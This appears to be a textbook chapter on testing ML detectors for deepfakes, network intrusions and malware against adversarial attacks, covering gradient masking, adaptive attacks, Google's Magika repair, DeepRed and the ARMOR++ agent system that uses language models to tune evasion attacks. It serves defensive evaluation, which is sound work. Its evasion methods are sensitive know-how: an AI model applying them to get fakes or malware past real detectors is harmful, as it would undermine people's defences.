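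An expert testifying in court should report how often the detector flags fakes, how often it flags authentic recordings, and how many files each rate is based on. Those files should resemble the disputed recording in compression, language and length. If nobody has tested the detector on similar recordings, its score deserves little weight. An expert can't turn the score into a probability of forgery without a starting probability, which depends on the other evidence and is for the court to judge. A clean result can't authenticate a recording. For that, the court needs the original device or file, an account of who has held it since, and testimony from someone who was there. The other side should get the file and the exact version of the detector so that its own expert can repeat the test.

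## Attacking the hardened system again and reading the result

An expert who repeats a vendor's test on the same version of a detector should get the vendor's figures, but those figures cover only the attacks the vendor tried. Attackers will look for ways to get past a new defence, so a test of it has to include an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

### Defences that stopped only the usual attacks

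*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The developers of all nine had claimed resistance to attackers with full knowledge. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of the gradient masking described earlier. New attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to 9% or less, within the budgets the developers had set, and partly circumvented the seventh. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the other two defences, kept 47% accuracy.

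The stolen upload from the first worked example shows how a defence can look effective to its developers when it isn't. Suppose the operator rounds each feature to the nearest 0.05 before the linear model scores it. A tiny change to a feature now leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD cannot find a direction in which to change the features, and the detector seems immune. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and get the same altered features as before (0.85, 0.55 and 0.45). These are all multiples of 0.05, so rounding leaves them unchanged and the score is again −0.06.

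Athalye and colleagues used a more general form of this trick against steps that have no usable gradient. Where a defence altered inputs at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also list signs that a gradient attack isn't searching properly:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access.
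- Random changes find evasive inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.
- The attack fails on some inputs even with no limit on the change.

Any one of these signs is a reason to distrust a low attack success rate, though a test that shows none of them can still miss an attack.

In 2026, the same problem affected research on the training-free image detectors described earlier, which judge a picture by how accurately an autoencoder can copy it. Earlier researchers had attacked one of these detectors using an ordinary classifier as a substitute, which left open whether anyone could attack the copying error itself. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* describes attacks on that error, tested on three detectors with 300 fakes and 100 real photographs. The attacks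 altered only the fakes, as a real attacker would. Changes of three or four steps out of 255 generally lowered the AUC to 0.5 or below.

In the study, an attack on one autoencoder's compressed version of the picture left one detector's AUC at about 0.4, and a larger budget raised it slightly. That rise is one of the warning signs listed. The attack was probably weak, since the study's other attack kept lowering the AUC. Another detector has an optional second score that partly restored detection and became more useful as the changes grew larger. But nobody had designed the attacks to fool that score, so the improvement still needs an adaptive test.

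An attack labelled adaptive may have been designed against a different defence from the one being tested. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) compares its own method, TRIM, with a defence based on entropy. It uses two adaptive attacks, which it describes as designed to evade the entropy defence. Average robustness scores under these attacks were 14% to 37% for the entropy defence and 58% to 91% for TRIM, depending on the detector and dataset. TRIM's scores are therefore weaker evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

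### Running an authorised exercise

Before the exercise, the operator and the testers should agree on a written scope that names the systems and accounts the testers may touch, the data they may use, the changes they may make to inputs, who can stop the exercise and who will see the results. The testers then work on an isolated copy of the system, so that a mistake can't disable the live detector or send a working attack to someone else's network. The copy needs the same model version, preprocessing, threshold and query limits, or the results may not apply to the live system.

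The table sets out the order, with invented results for a media detector tested on 1,000 fakes.

| Step | What the testers do | Fakes caught | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Submit unaltered fakes and authentic files | 900 | How many errors occur without an attacker |
| Simple changes | Add noise, resize or recompress, without feedback | 860 | Whether someone with no expertise gets through |
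| Transfer | Build attacks on substitute models | 700 | How much protection comes from keeping the model private |
| Limited queries | Use the verdicts, up to the live system's limit | 520 | Whether that limit is low enough |
| Full knowledge | Use the model, threshold and defence | 40 | How much would be lost if the model leaked |

For a NIDS, the testers would use padding and delays in the second step and check at every step that the altered traffic still carries a working attack.

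Starting with simple changes saves effort. If recompression alone had cut the number caught to 300, the operator could have fixed that before paying anyone to train substitute models. For the transfer step, testers can use RAID, which Eddoubi and colleagues released partly because making attacked images takes so much work. But RAID is public, so a vendor may have trained on it, and testers should also build some attacks of their own.

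The last two rows are reasons for different actions. With limited queries, the attacker used the verdicts to get 180 more fakes past the detector, so it may be worth lowering the query limit. If the catch had fallen only from 700 to 690, a stricter limit would gain very little. The fall to 40 with full knowledge is a reason to guard the model file and keep other checks in place, but it doesn't mean that an outsider would get 96% of fakes through.

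After a repair, the testers have to attack the detector again. Suppose the operator retrains it on the altered fakes from the exercise. It then catches 850 of the query attack's old fakes when the testers replay them, but only 560 when they run the attack afresh against the repaired model, using fakes that played no part in the repair. The operator should plan on 560, since an attacker would also adapt to the repaired model. (In the face-forgery experiments described earlier, Serrano and colleagues measured only the equivalent of the first figure.) The testers also need to run the authentic files again, because a repair that simply makes the detector more likely to call any file fake will catch more fakes too.

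### Google's repair of a malware pipeline

Google's 2025 study of Gmail, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, follows a real system through attack, repair and deployment. It concerns email attachments, so its numbers don't apply to network traffic or fake media.

Gmail first checks attachments against known signatures. File-type classifiers then route each file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF malware. The researchers attacked one of these classifiers, a neural network called Magika. If an attacker makes Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never check it. At the time, Gmail used the model that Google had published as open source, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on it.

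Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its size. When the researchers ignored file formats, changing five bytes was enough to fool it 90% of the time. When they worked with seven common formats and changed only bytes that could vary without breaking the file, they needed to change 13. With permission from the Gmail team, they also sent one altered malicious PDF through the whole service to a second account of their own. Getting past Gmail's other checks took further changes, and a single file doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

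The researchers then looked for a private version of the model that would resist attacks built on the public one. They tested each idea against attackers who knew the method but not its secrets.

| Private version | Attacker with few substitutes | Better-prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 35% success with 10 bytes | Close to a white-box attack with enough substitutes |
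| Reads different parts of the file | Much less success | Over 90% with many substitutes |
| Adversarial training | Little success with small changes | Nearly 100% once the change exceeded the training budget |
| Public model retrained so that its gradients differ | Less success | Far fewer bytes needed after training substitutes the same way |
| Scrambles its input with a secret key | Not reported separately | 20% with 50 bytes and 512 substitutes |

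Several of these repairs would have looked good if testing had stopped at the middle column. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed 10 bytes and to below 90% when they changed 15.

Their repair applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block before the model reads it. An attacker without the key can't easily tell how a change to the file will alter the model's input. Full encryption would also hide the patterns from the model, and accuracy fell as the researchers added rounds. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail.

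The results of 90% success with 13 bytes and 20% with 50 bytes aren't directly comparable, because the first attacker had the model and the second had only substitutes. Part of the improvement came from making the model private, as the first row of the table shows. Someone who obtained the private model and its key could still fool it, and according to the study, attacking the live model directly works better than transferring an attack from a substitute. Large random changes also sometimes succeed.

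The number of bytes changed is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Nobody looks at the unused parts of a malicious file, so an attacker may be able to change a thousand bytes as easily as ten. The researchers acknowledge this and aimed only to stop the router from being the weakest part of the pipeline. They measured how often the router errs, not how much more malware Gmail stops.

They suspect that scrambling works because file types differ so much that the model can still tell them apart afterwards. Scrambling might destroy the faint pixel traces that some media detectors depend on, so an operator would need to measure accuracy before adopting it.

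### A multi-stage test of network detectors

*DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) tested five detection models against an intruder's whole operation, including gathering information about the network, running commands on an infected machine and sending out stolen data. All of these steps went through a command-and-control channel, the connection an intruder uses to control a compromised computer.

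The testers train a substitute model on another detector's outputs and use it to find feature values that evade detection. They then change real packets to match those values during the operation and confirm that the intruder's commands still work. The substitute doesn't share the target's features, training data or architecture, so this test is harder than most transfer tests, where the two models usually share at least their features.

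Hajizadeh and colleagues report that the method reduced detection rates by up to 20%. It isn't clear whether this means 20 percentage points or 20% of the original rate. At that maximum, a detector that had caught 60% of malicious flows would catch 40% under the first reading and 48% under the second. Either drop is much smaller than the near-total evasion in some of the traffic experiments described earlier, but the tasks and detectors differ too much for a direct comparison.

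The attacker also needs less access to the victim than elShehaby and Matrawy assumed, because the attacker can train the substitute on the outputs of a similar detector, bought or rented.

### Agents that choose the attack

DeepRed automates much of the search, but its developers chose the strategy. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives part of that choice to language models. One model examines a fake picture and marks areas that look promising to attack. Another sets and adjusts the parameters of five known attack methods. Ordinary optimisation code then combines the results of those methods. The system develops its attacks on three substitute detectors and, by design, never queries the target.

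ARMOR++ succeeded on 44% of 713 low-quality fakes from the AADD-2025 competition against a target detector of a different type from the substitutes. An earlier version of the agent system succeeded on 40%, and the best conventional method in the comparison on 20%. On 693 high-quality fakes, ARMOR++ succeeded 32% of the time. All the detectors were trained on the same data, which a real attacker might not have.

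The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Success on low-quality fakes |
|---|---|
| Complete | 44% |
| No model to adjust the settings | 29% |
| No model to examine the picture | 22% |
| Results mixed equally, without optimisation | 10% |
| No agents at all | 1% |

Removing the mixing step, which uses no language model, caused a larger loss than removing any other single part. The last version also did worse than a simple published attack, which succeeded 7% of the time, so its fixed settings must have suited the task badly. The comparison therefore shows that the language models chose better settings than the defaults, but not that they chose better ones than a specialist would.

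Some details make the 44% uncertain. The agents could raise the pixel budget to 16/255 when progress stalled, while the conventional attacks had 8/255. The image quality figures also conflict. Against one substitute, the attack succeeded on every picture, with an average SSIM of 0.98. The 316 pictures that fooled the target had an average of 0.69. If these were the same altered pictures, the other 397 would need an average SSIM of about 1.21, above the maximum of 1. When Korgialas and colleagues explain their SSIM figures, they allow that each detector may have received a different version of each picture, but elsewhere they say they chose one final version before testing the target. If they chose versions separately for each target, the attack had more information than a real attacker who couldn't query the target.

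Adversarial training lowered ARMOR++'s success rate to 20%, and random resizing lowered it to 28%. Korgialas and colleagues didn't let the attack adapt to either defence, and they say a fully adaptive test is still needed.

The attack and the language models together used about 100 seconds of graphics-processor time per picture. At an assumed price of a dollar an hour, that costs about 3 cents per picture, or 6 cents per success at the reported rate. Previously, a forger's main cost would have been expertise, and automation replaces some of it by choosing and tuning the methods. The forger still has to obtain or train suitable substitutes and get the system running. An intruder attacking a NIDS also has to keep the attack working in real packets, and DeepRed's developers had to build software to do this. Automation therefore probably lowers the cost more for forgers than for intruders. Defenders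 can use the same tools, and a test that takes 100 seconds per picture is short enough to repeat after every update.

### Reading a test report

A single success rate doesn't show how the result depends on the budget. The table gives invented results for two versions of a detector, each tested on the same 500 fakes.

| Largest change to any pixel | Caught by old version | Caught by hardened version |
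|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 440 |
| 2/255 | 200 | 400 |
| 4/255 | 60 | 360 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 350 |
| No limit | 0 | 345 |

The hardened version looks far better, but the last row suggests that the attack got stuck. With no limit on the change, an attacker could turn the fake into an authentic photograph that the detector accepts, so a working attack should bring the count to zero. The 360 at 4/255 may therefore be much too high as well. The report should also give the number of false alarms at the same threshold. If the hardened version flags 40 of 1,000 authentic files and the old one flagged 10, part of the gain may come from an effectively lower threshold.

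Every count also has a margin of error. The 360 out of 500 is 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 76%. A difference between two results can be real even when their intervals overlap. On the low-quality fakes, the intervals for ARMOR++ and its predecessor overlap (41% to 48% and 36% to 43%). But both systems attacked the same pictures, so the comparison depends on the pictures where only one of them succeeded. ARMOR++ alone succeeded on 74 and its predecessor alone on 40, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

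A report with no successful attacks needs the same care. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, this gives 0.99%, the limit of about 1% used in earlier examples. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

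The trials also have to be independent. Testers who make 30 altered versions of each of ten fakes have 300 files, but the versions of one fake may well pass or fail together. If they always do, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

The bound applies only to the attack the testers ran, on inputs like theirs, and running more trials doesn't extend it to other attacks. Averaging results over several attacks can also understate the risk. If two attacks each fool the detector on 20% of inputs, but never on the same ones, an attacker who can try both succeeds on 40%.

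### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can ask most of what matters without seeing the model:

- Did the tests use the version, preprocessing and threshold that we would run?
- Who designed the attacks, and did they know how the defence works?
- What could they change, and how did they confirm that each altered input still served the attacker's purpose?
- How many separate inputs did they use, and how many got through at each budget?
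- How many false alarms did the same threshold produce on data like ours?
- Did anyone build new attacks after the last repair, or only replay the old ones?
- Which updates lead to a new test, and will we see the results?
- May we, or testers we choose, attack an isolated copy?

A vendor may have good reason to keep the details of an attack private, but it can still give counts, budgets and dates. If it refuses to allow any independent test, users have reason to rely less on the detector, for instance by not letting it approve anything on its own.

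### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not set a minimum detection rate or specify which attacks to test.

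It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Many detectors fall outside Article 15. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, so an ordinary NIDS is unlikely to count as high-risk. The list of high-risk biometric uses also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. But a deepfake detector that police use to judge the reliability of evidence probably counts as high-risk. Because the classification depends on the intended use, not the technology, an operator should take legal advice on that use.

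NIST guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends that organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines terms for attacks and surveys known defences, but sets no pass mark. A buyer who wants a particular test, such as a fresh adaptive attack after each major update, therefore has to write it into the contract.
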